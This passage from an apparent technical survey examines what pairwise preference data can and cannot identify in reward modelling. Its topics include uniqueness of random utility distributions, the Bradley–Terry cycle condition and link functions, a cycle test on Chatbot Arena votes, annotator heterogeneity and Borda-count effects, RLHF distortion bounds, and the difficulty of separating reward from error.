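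3. Write each of these rankings as a column of numbers, with one entry per pair. For the pair {a, b}, the entry is 1 if the ranking puts a above b and 0 otherwise. Add a 1 at the bottom of every column. The distribution is unique if and only if the rank of the resulting matrix (its number of linearly independent columns) equals the number of columns.

When people split evenly on every pair of three responses, each of the six rankings can have a probability of up to 1/2, so all six pass the second step. The matrix then has six columns but only four rows, so its rank is at most 4 and the distribution isn't unique. In the example where everyone prefers a to c, only three rankings pass, and their columns are independent, so the distribution is unique.

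Checking only the rankings in the fitted distribution, without the second step, cannot establish uniqueness. For the 50–50 win rates, a solver might return a, b, c and c, b, a with probability 1/2 each. The columns for these two rankings are independent, but many other distributions fit. Standard solvers often return a distribution like this. The representations of any given win rates form a polytope of their own, and Sprumont notes that each of its corners uses a minimal set of rankings that can produce the win rates. The rankings in such a set are always affinely independent. Caradonna and Turansick prove a similar result for complete data, where a representation is a corner if and only if the choices implied by its rankings are linearly independent. Passing the rank check alone therefore shows only that the solver stopped at a corner.

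The analyst can test uniqueness without solving a separate program for every ranking. They start from a corner solution and maximise the total probability of the rankings it doesn't use. If the maximum is zero, every representation uses only the rankings in the corner solution, and since these are affinely independent, there is only one representation. If the maximum is above zero, the maximising solution is another representation. With the win rates from Fishburn's example, starting from his first population gives his second, which shares no rankings with the first, so the maximum is 1.

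This program has one unknown for every ranking, so with many responses it helps to use the network that Chang and colleagues use to check rationalizability. The pairs determine a unique distribution if and only if they determine all the Block–Marschak polynomials and the resulting diagram passes the graphical test. The analyst can therefore first check whether only one set of polynomials fits the win rates and, if so, apply the graphical test.

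### Bradley–Terry win rates never determine the rankings

If win rates on three or more alternatives follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, more than one distribution over rankings always fits them. Gumbel noise gives every ranking positive probability, so the smallest face containing the win rates is the whole polytope. Its n! corners can't be affinely independent, because a space of n(n − 1)/2 dimensions has at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 affinely independent points. With three alternatives, at most 4 of the 6 corners can be independent, and with four, at most 7 of the 24.

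The argument works for any noise that makes every ranking possible, including Gumbel noise and the normal noise of the probit model. The rewards themselves may still be unique. Caradonna and Turansick point out that if the noise terms are independent draws from one known distribution with positive density everywhere, and the analyst fixes the reward of one reference alternative, then the win rates against that alternative determine all the other rewards. But the distribution over rankings that these rewards imply is unique only under that noise assumption.

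Suppose the rewards of a, b and c are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so that exp(r) is 4, 2 and 1. Annotators then prefer a to b 67% of the time, b to c 67% of the time, and a to c 80% of the time. The model predicts that 57% would choose a from all three. But these win rates also fit populations in which that share is as low as 47% or as high as 67%. Since 33% of annotators prefer b to a and 20% prefer c to a, at least 47% must prefer a to both. The share can't exceed 67%, because only that many prefer a to b.

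### Bounding what remains unknown

When several distributions fit, the analyst can still calculate how common a given ranking could be. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, do this with two linear programs. The analyst chooses any set of rankings, then finds the highest and lowest total probability it can have while the distribution still reproduces the observed choices. The set might contain a single ranking, or all the rankings that put a first. For the Bradley–Terry example, the programs give these results:

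| Ranking | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share | Share under independent Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 33% | 53% | 38% |
| a, c, b | 13% | 33% | 19% |
| b, a, c | 13% | 33% | 23% |
| b, c, a | 0% | 20% | 6% |
| c, a, b | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| c, b, a | 0% | 20% | 5% |

The comparisons show that at least a third of annotators hold the ranking a, b, c, whatever the noise, but not whether any hold the reverse. Under the fitted model, 5% of annotators like the jokey answer best and the brief one least, but the true figure could be zero or four times as high.

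These bounds apply to each ranking separately and can't all be reached at once. If 53% of annotators hold the ranking a, b, c, then 20% must hold its reverse, because other annotators' votes have to cancel those of the extra people who hold a, b, c. To study a combination of rankings, the analyst should therefore run the programs on the whole set instead of adding up the individual bounds.

Sher and colleagues designed the programs to work with any collection of menus. If nobody compared b with c, the analyst leaves out that constraint, and the bounds widen or stay the same. With the other two win rates unchanged, the lowest possible share of annotators who rank the options a, b, c falls from 33% to zero, because all the annotators who put a first might prefer c to b.

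For some questions, the analyst can again use the network of Block–Marschak polynomials instead of a larger program over all the rankings. The share of people who would choose alternative *a* from an unobserved menu is a sum of weights in the network, so the analyst can bound it directly. The highest possible probability of a single ranking is the largest flow that can run along its entire path.

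Assumptions about preferences can make the bounds much tighter, even when they don't make the distribution unique. Suppose correct answers differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Sprumont proves that pairwise comparisons determine the choice probabilities for every menu when preferences are single-peaked along a known order, and also for a wider class he calls sequentially binary.

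If annotators have single-peaked preferences over a short, a medium and a long answer, none of them likes the medium answer least, so each prefers it to at least one of the others. The share who prefer medium to short and the share who prefer medium to long therefore add up to 100% plus the share who prefer medium to both. If the two shares are 60% and 70%, then 30% choose medium from all three.

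With four lengths, pairwise comparisons may still not determine a unique distribution over rankings. Suppose everyone prefers answers of 100 or 200 words to answers of 50 or 400, and annotators split evenly between 100 and 200 and between 50 and 400. Both of Fishburn's populations fit these comparisons, and both are single-peaked.

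## What a Bradley–Terry reward model recovers

Comparing every pair among four responses gives six win rates. These are far too few to determine a distribution over rankings, but more than enough to determine a Bradley–Terry reward, which has only three free numbers once the analyst fixes the reward of one response. With ten responses, there are 45 win rates and nine free numbers. The main risk with a Bradley–Terry model is therefore that no reward fits the data, rather than that many different rewards fit it.

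The noise assumption makes this possible by leaving the rewards as the only unknowns, but pairwise data can't confirm that the noise has the assumed form. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, independent Gumbel noise implies that 57% of annotators would choose a from all three responses. If the Gumbel distribution is reversed, so that its long tail points down instead of up, the difference between two draws is still logistic. The same rewards therefore produce the same pairwise win rates, but the share choosing a from all three becomes 61%. Yellott (1980) notes in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* that earlier work had established when models with different noise are empirically indistinguishable.

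### The cycle condition

The log odds of choosing a over b are ℓ(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / p(b, a)]. A Bradley–Terry reward must satisfy r(a) − r(b) = ℓ(a, b) for every compared pair. If annotators choose a over b with odds of 4 to 1, and b over c with odds of 3 to 2, the model holds only if they choose a over c with the product of those odds, 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

The general rule, called the cycle condition, is that the log odds must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that when chains of comparisons connect all the responses and no win rate is 0 or 1, an exact reward exists if and only if this condition holds. The reward is then unique up to an additive constant.

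One direction holds because the differences between rewards sum to zero around any closed loop, which is also why no reward fits the earlier cyclic win rates of 2/3.

Conversely, if the condition holds, any response can serve as a reference with a reward of 0. The reward of another response y is then the sum of the log odds along a chain of comparisons from y to the reference. Every chain gives the same sum, because going out along one chain and back along another forms one or more closed loops, and the log odds around each loop add up to zero. If annotators compared y with y′, one chain from y goes through y′ first, so r(y) = ℓ(y, y′) + r(y′). The rewards therefore reproduce the log odds of every compared pair.

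To prove uniqueness, suppose another reward function, s, also fits. Then r(y) − r(y′) = s(y) − s(y′) for every compared pair, so r − s has the same value for both responses in the pair. Since chains of comparisons connect all the responses, r − s is constant.

If the comparisons don't connect all the responses, each connected group has its own additive constant. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links an answer about mortgages to a poem about autumn. If a reward model scores the mortgage answer 3 and the poem 1, the comparisons provide no evidence that the mortgage answer is better. Responses to a single prompt can also have several constants, for instance if annotators compare a with b and c with d, but never compare a or b with c or d.

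A neural network produces one number for every response, but its architecture and training, not the annotators' choices, determine the constant shared by all responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons determine only the parameters that affect reward differences. If a linear reward model includes prompt length as a feature, that feature's coefficient could take any value, because prompt length is the same for both responses and cancels out.

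A connected set of m compared pairs among n responses has m − n + 1 independent loops. Eight responses with every pair compared have 21 independent loops, and it is enough to check loops of three responses. This is much easier than a complete check for random utility, but the cycle condition is much harder to satisfy because it consists of equations, not inequalities. If one win rate changes slightly, the condition usually fails, while a random utility model can often still fit the data.

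As with random utility, scores can always fit comparisons that form no closed loops. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their test of fit can never detect a misfit in such data.

### How the link function sets the scale

Even when a reward exists, its unit depends on the link function. If 73% of annotators choose a over b, the reward gap is about 1.0 under the logistic link and 0.61 under the standard normal one. Choosing a logistic link doesn't fully fix the unit, because the scale of the noise must also be set. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from logistic noise with a scale of 1. With a scale of 2, the same 73% would mean a gap of 2.0.

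Rescaling can't remove the difference between the two links, which can even change which response has the highest reward. Suppose annotators choose a over b 99% of the time, c over b 89% of the time and d over c 89% of the time, and make no other comparisons. Setting the reward of b to 0 gives:

| Response | Reward under the logistic link | Reward under the normal link |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4.60 | 2.33 |
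| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 2.09 | 1.23 |
| d | 4.18 | 2.45 |

The logistic and normal links both fit all three win rates exactly, but the logistic link ranks a best and predicts that it beats d 60% of the time, while the normal link ranks d best and predicts that it beats a 55% of the time. The links can't disagree about the best response if annotators compare every pair and both links fit exactly, because the response that wins more than half of a pair's comparisons then has the higher reward under either link.

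Comparing a third pair partly tests the link. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.731, b beats c with probability 0.731, and a beats c with probability 0.881. The log odds are 1, 1 and 2, so the logistic link fits exactly. Under the normal link, the first two gaps are 0.616 each and add up to 1.232, but the third win rate implies a gap of 1.179. A normal model fitted to the first two pairs would therefore predict 89.1% for the third instead of 88.1%. This difference would reach twice its standard error with around 9,000 labels on each pair.

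In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) developed a test that takes the link as an input, so an analyst can check several candidates against the same comparisons. If we don't restrict the link to a short list, we can learn very little about the size of the rewards from a few comparisons. For example, if a beats b 70% of the time, b beats c 80% of the time and a beats c 90% of the time, the reward gap between b and c could be 1.1 times the gap between a and b, or 10 times, because some increasing link fits either ratio.

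With enough variety in the data, the reward is unique up to scale and a constant for each prompt, even if the link is unknown. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) gives a sufficient condition. Suppose two rewards, each with its own link, produce the same win rates. Then some increasing function m converts every gap under the first reward into the corresponding gap under the second. Gaps add along a chain of three responses, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v) whenever the data contain a triple with consecutive gaps u and v. If such triples exist for every gap u in the range of the data and every sufficiently small gap v, m must be multiplication by a constant.

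A handful of responses to one prompt can't supply that many different gaps. A dataset with many prompts might come close, but the argument then holds only if the link is the same for every prompt.

### What the fit converges to when no reward is exact

Training produces a reward model whether or not the cycle condition holds. Makur and Singh prove that, for the logistic, normal and similar links, the best fit is unique up to a constant even when the condition fails, provided that the comparisons are connected and the win rates are bounded away from 0 and 1. A unique fitted reward is therefore not evidence that the model is correct.

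Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what this best fit is. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

the sum of w(y, y′) × KL(p(y, y′), σ(r(y) − r(y′))) over all compared pairs.

Here w(y, y′) is the share of comparisons that involve the pair, and KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the extra loss from predicting a win rate of q when the true rate is p. Training projects the true win rates onto the set of win rates that a reward can produce, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. If some reward reproduces the true win rates exactly, the sum can reach zero and the weights make no difference.

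At the minimum, the model predicts the correct total number of wins for each response. It may still be wrong about every individual pair.

Xing gives an example in which this reverses the order of two responses. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose A over B and A over C with log odds ε, and B over C with log odds 5ε, because they notice the difference between B and C more easily. A majority therefore prefers the better response in every pair. With ε = 0.4 and equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit is:

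| Pair | True share choosing the first | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 88% | 75% |

The fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B above A because B wins 64% of its comparisons overall, largely by beating C so often, while A wins only 60%. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards always rank the options by average win rate, which is the same as ranking them by Borda count. No other link function would fit these data exactly either, because if A has the higher reward, it must beat C at least as often as B does.

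The log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0 instead of zero. Xing shows that the fit is close to an ordinary least-squares projection when the log odds are small. With equal weights, this projection subtracts a third of that sum, about 0.67, from each step. The gap between A and B changes from 0.4 to about −0.27, which reverses their order.

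This splits the log odds into differences between scores and a remainder that circulates around the loops. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses the same split to estimate scores and cycles together. A reward model discards the whole remainder, whose share of the total squared log odds, called the cyclic share, is 31% in Xing's example.

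The fit also depends on how often the developer shows annotators each pair. If annotators compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the same win rates put A ahead of B by 0.09. More labels don't remove this dependence, because it comes from the proportions of the comparisons.

The recovered rewards can even depend on the fitting method. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) ranks items with a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, and scores each item by how often the walk visits it. This method recovers the same rewards as maximum likelihood if a Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In Xing's example, with equal numbers of comparisons, the random walk puts A ahead by 0.01. The paper proves that when there are many items, the random walk and the Borda count can disagree even if the departure from the model is about the smallest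 a test can reliably detect.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) therefore defines the scores it estimates as the least-squares projection of the log odds, so they have a clear meaning even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The scores are still a summary of the comparisons, and in Xing's example they also rank B first.

Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on synthetic data with 16 items. They built two sets of win rates with the same projection, only one of which followed a Bradley–Terry model exactly, and trained a small neural network on samples from each. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was close to the projection in both cases. The average error in the predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the set that didn't. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the error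 for the latter set only from 10.2 to 6.6 points.

A real reward model may fit badly because of cycles, but also because its network can't distinguish some responses. Dong and colleagues show that the excess loss is exactly the sum of two parts, one from this failure and one from the remaining mismatch between the win rates and the reward. If a network represents two responses identically, it must predict a 50% win rate between them, whatever annotators choose. A larger network can reduce this problem, but no network that outputs a single reward for each response can fit a cycle.

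### Testing for cycles in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing used 57,477 of its votes, on 64 models, to test whether giving each model a single score could explain the results. After dropping ties, which made up 31% of votes, Xing kept the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes and took the largest connected group. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. These pairs contain 74 − (32 − 1) = 43 independent loops.

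The cyclic share of the observed log odds was 4.2%. Sampling error alone would produce some cycles, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model, used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and recalculated the share each time. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% were below 3.5% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same result (p = 0.007). Both tests reject the hypothesis that a single Bradley–Terry score for each model can describe the votes.

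The misfit is small, however. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. Part of that loss is sampling error, and Xing's rough correction for it leaves about 0.0013 bits. For a nearly evenly matched pair, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the win rate.

Xing also derives an approximation for small log odds, in which the loss in natural-log units is one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. For these data it gives a loss of 0.0038 bits, close to the measured 0.0034, even though some log odds are as large as 1.8.

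No single cycle explains the result. The most extreme loop of three models had a z-score of about 3.0, which is unremarkable given how many loops Xing examined. The rejection holds if the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It weakens when each tie counts as half a win for both models, with p = 0.06 on the same 74 pairs, and the result is no longer significant if the threshold also admits pairs with few decisive votes. Counting ties this way pulls every win rate towards 50%, which may hide real cycles, but the conclusion still depends on how the analyst treats almost a third of the votes.

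The rejection applies to scores for whole models, averaged over prompts and voters, so it doesn't show that individual responses lack a Bradley–Terry reward. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for stories. On code, model A beats both B and C 98% of the time, and B and C are equally good. On stories, A and B are equally good, and both beat C 98% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fits each kind of prompt exactly. But in the pooled votes, A beats B 74% of the time and B beats C 74% of the time, which under Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C 89% of the time, when it actually does so 98% of the time.

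A test of a reward model would need loops of comparisons among responses to the same prompt, which Arena votes rarely provide.

### What passing the test would certify

If the exact win rates satisfy the cycle condition, one reward reproduces all of them under the logistic link, and it is unique up to a constant for each connected group. This reward doesn't depend on how often annotators compared each pair. However, the guarantee covers only the compared pairs. As Makur and Singh point out, nobody can tell from those pairs whether the others would fit the same model.

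With real data, passing means only that the test found no significant departure, and the result depends heavily on which test is used. An old test by Kendall and Smith counts cycles among majority preferences, so it would miss the misfit in Xing's three-response example. Singh and Davidov compared it with a test that measures how far the results depart from the fitted scores. They simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and cycles among four of the items, using outcomes that record a margin of victory. The Kendall–Smith test detected the misfit 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate, while theirs detected it 82% of the time.

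Even a good overall test can miss a few cycles in a large dataset. Singh and Davidov prove that their overall test can't detect the misfit if the number of cyclic triples grows more slowly than the number of items and no cycle is extremely strong. An analyst who already suspects particular items has a much better chance of detecting it by testing those items separately.

A perfect fit also doesn't reveal what the reward measures. Xing shows that the reward can absorb a constant annotator bias towards bullet points without creating any cycles. The model then fits exactly, but its reward is the annotators' considered judgment plus a bonus for bullet points.

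The reward may not even come from anyone's judgment. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. A developer could do this by generating every "preferred" response with a strong language model and every "rejected" one with a weak model, without asking anyone to judge them. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing it and the weak model's. A response that the strong model writes 3% of the time and the weak model 1% of the time gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, whether or not anyone would prefer it.

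## When annotators differ or misjudge

A Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce every win rate without being anyone's utility, or even the average of everyone's utilities. This can happen when annotators have different tastes, or when their labels don't match what they would conclude after careful thought.

### One label per person

Suppose each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and compares response a with response b once. Most of them slightly prefer a, and the rest strongly prefer b:

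| Share of annotators | Utility of a minus utility of b | Probability of choosing a |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
| 30% | −3 | 4.7% |
| Everyone | −0.2 on average | 52.6% |

Response a wins the vote, although its mean utility is lower by 0.2. A reward model fitted to these votes puts a ahead by 0.10, and more annotators would only make that figure more precise.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) explains the reversal. Single labels reveal the average win probability, which can favor one option while the average utility gap favors the other, because the logistic curve flattens out. A gap of 1 moves a person's choice probability 23 points from 50%, while a gap of 3 moves it only 45 points. If the minority's gap were 300 instead of 3, option a would still win 51% of the votes. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri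 and Farias, 2025) shows with a similar example that the resulting loss of utility has no upper limit.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

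Preference datasets normally have only a few labels from each person. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Why no estimator can recover mean utility

A different fitting method can't solve this problem. The same 52.6% would result if every annotator preferred a by 0.10. In that population a has the higher mean utility, and in the original one b does, so any method that uses only the votes must rank a and b incorrectly for one of the two populations.

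Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version for people who always choose the response they like better. Even with unlimited votes on every pair, any method will order the mean utilities wrongly for some population. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to every continuous link function except a linear one, provided there are at least two responses and two types of people. A linear link can't hold for utility gaps of every size, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1.

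Shirali and colleagues defend mean utility as the target because adding a constant to all of one person's utilities, which doesn't change that person's choices, also doesn't change which response has the highest average. It can change which person is worst off, so a rule that favours the worst off has no definite answer. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. The weights remain a social and political choice, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

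### The link to Borda count

When annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this holds however much the annotators disagree. The rule counts only places in a ranking, so a response that an annotator loves gains no more than one they barely rank first. It also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by marking down a strong rival to their favourite.

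Shirali and colleagues show how this can favour a response that nobody likes much. Three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest mean utility, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the fitted reward ranks it first.

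The winner can also depend on which responses the developer happens to include. In another of their examples, two equally large groups have these utilities:

| Response | First group | Second group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| b | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If c makes up 2% of the sampled responses and a and b share the rest equally, the fit correctly ranks b first. If c makes up 4%, it ranks a first.

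To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

Pooled labels can also come from annotators who were given different instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. They then trained a model to give each response a range of scores, which is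 wide when labels conflict. Ranking responses by the bottom of that range reduced the rate to 13%.

### How much utility pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. They scale utilities between 0 and 1, and assume that a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means more consistent choices. If β is 5, a person whose utilities for two responses differ by 1, the largest possible gap, chooses the better response 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a training method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data.

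With one label per person and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

The bound is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 when β is large. To see where it comes from, suppose just under 20% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and all the others 0.1. With β equal to 5, the votes on every pair split 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the votes don't distinguish it from the others, so a method can only pick at random.

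RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues compare it with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains no reward model. Instead, it looks for a policy, a probability distribution over responses, that wins at least half its comparisons against any other permitted policy. For large β, the distortions are:

| Method | Training can move the model freely | Training must stay close to the original model |
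|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one label per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The guarantee for Nash learning has a short proof. The win rate of x over y exceeds one half by at most β(u(x)/4 − k·u(y)), where k = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. This bound is linear in the utilities, so it also holds for averages over people and responses. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, so a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility must be at least k times the highest average utility. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4k), which equals the minimum above.

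A small version of their construction shows why staying close to the original model makes RLHF so much worse. Let β be 5. Suppose 97% of people give c a utility of 1, a 0.2 and b 0, while the other 3% give b a utility of 1 and a and c 0. The average utilities are 0.97 for c, 0.19 for a and 0.03 for b. People choose b over c 3.6% of the time but a over c only 3.2% of the time, because the 3% strongly prefer b to c. If c appears in the comparisons 150 times as often as a or b, the fit depends mostly on these two figures and scores b above a. That does no harm if training can move the model to c. But if the original model almost never writes c and training must stay close to it, the choice is between a and b, and RLHF chooses b even though a has the higher average utility.

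These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model trained on one label per pair, from a randomly chosen type, agreed with the mean utility on 89.6% of test pairs. A model trained on pairs that all three types labelled the same way reached 93.9%.

### The sign estimator

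Mean utility becomes partly recoverable if we assume, as Aouad and colleagues do, that individual utilities are symmetric around the mean. The gap between a person's utilities for two responses is then as likely to be 2 above the average gap as 2 below it. If the average gap is zero, a gap of t is as common as a gap of −t, and the votes split evenly because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. Raising everyone's gap by the same amount raises the win rate, so a majority always prefers the response with the higher mean utility.

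Their sign estimator fits the reward function whose ordering agrees with as many labels as possible. It replaces the logistic loss with a count of disagreements, which they approximate with a smooth function because minimising the exact count is NP-hard. The sign estimator would avoid the reversal in Xing's three-response example, where the majority prefers the better response in every pair.

The sign estimator can't correct a misleading majority. In the 70–30 example, a wins the vote, so the estimator also ranks a first. The symmetry assumption fails there because 70% of the gaps are 1.2 above the average and 30% are 2.8 below it. The assumption excludes small groups with strong feelings, like the low-income students. Cyclic majorities would show that the assumption is false, since mean utilities can't form a cycle, but votes on a single pair can't test it.

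Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 participants in a US survey and judge 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. They then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. Standard reward modelling ranked about 12% of the pairs differently from that average, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator did better even though nothing forced the utilities to be symmetric, and its advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between people. But a single language model produced all the judgments, so real people may disagree in different ways.

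### Several reward functions instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of reward functions instead of a single one. The functions have weights that add up to 1, and the ensemble should be pairwise calibrated, so if 70% of annotators prefer a to b, the functions that score a above b should have a total weight of 0.7.

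Only the order of the scores matters for calibration, so each reward function acts as a ranking. For one prompt, a perfectly calibrated ensemble is therefore a random utility model that fits the pairwise win rates. Such an ensemble exists only if the win rates lie in the linear ordering polytope, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding one is NP-hard. Approximate calibration needs few reward functions. If we draw k annotators at random and use their rankings, the expected squared error for each pair is at most 1/(4k), so 25 rankings keep the typical error within 10 percentage points.

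Usually, more than one ensemble matches the votes. When every pair of the three mortgage answers splits 50–50, an even mix of the rankings a > b > c and c > b > a fits as well as an even mix of b > a > c and c > a > b. If a developer trains one language model on each reward function and picks a model at random for each user, the first ensemble can give a to about half the users and b to none, while the second can give b to about half and a to none. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any calibrated ensemble rather than the true one.

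Calibration keeps minority views from disappearing, which a single reward can't guarantee. But it doesn't measure how strongly people hold those views, and an analyst shouldn't read the members of the ensemble as real groups of annotators.

### Reward, attention and default tendencies

Even a single annotator's labels may not reveal that person's utilities. A response can read well and contain an error that few people notice, or win votes because of its formatting. Xing models this by writing the log odds of choosing a over b as

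ℓ(a, b) = d(a, b) + α(a, b) × [v(a) − v(b)].

Here v is the reward the annotator would assign after weighing all the relevant information. The attention multiplier α(a, b) is zero or positive, and small when the difference between the responses is hard to see. The default tendency d(a, b) covers any bias towards a that is unrelated to v, such as a habit of choosing the response on the left.

Suppose annotators choose a over b 73% of the time, so the log odds are 1. All of these explanations fit:

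| v(a) − v(b) | Attention | Default towards a | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Xing proves that the same freedom exists for any number of responses. Take any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, any rewards v and any non-negative attention multipliers. For each pair, set

d(a, b) = ℓ(a, b) − α(a, b) × [v(a) − v(b)].

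Substituting this into the model gives back ℓ(a, b), so the model reproduces every choice probability. Since v was arbitrary, the choices rule out no reward function. This is true even if the cycle condition holds and the Bradley–Terry reward is unique, because that uniqueness assumes α = 1 and d = 0 for every pair.

Ruling out default tendencies lets the choices determine the order of two responses wherever there is a majority, but the sizes of the gaps in reward are still arbitrary. Setting α(a, b) = ℓ(a, b) / [v(a) − v(b)] reproduces the data whenever this number is non-negative, so any reward that never contradicts a majority fits.

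Pairs on which annotators split 50–50 are the hardest to interpret. The responses may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that nobody noticed, in which case α is zero and the gap between them could be any size. A Bradley–Terry model gives the two responses equal rewards in both cases.

### The earlier argument about irrational agents

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reached a conclusion about behaviour in general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. This planner plays the same role as Xing's default tendencies,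 which can account for whatever the reward doesn't explain.

It seems natural to reject such a planner as contrived and look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person has no preferences and just behaves this way.
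- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always chooses the worst action.

An accurate account of someone's goals and biases would probably take a longer program, though the argument for this is informal. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's reward from its exact opposite. Xing's model excludes this reversal when there are no default tendencies, because attention can't be negative.

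Armstrong and Mindermann already assume complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour doesn't help. They conclude that we need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and errors, so they must already share some such assumptions.

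### Assumptions that would separate reward from error

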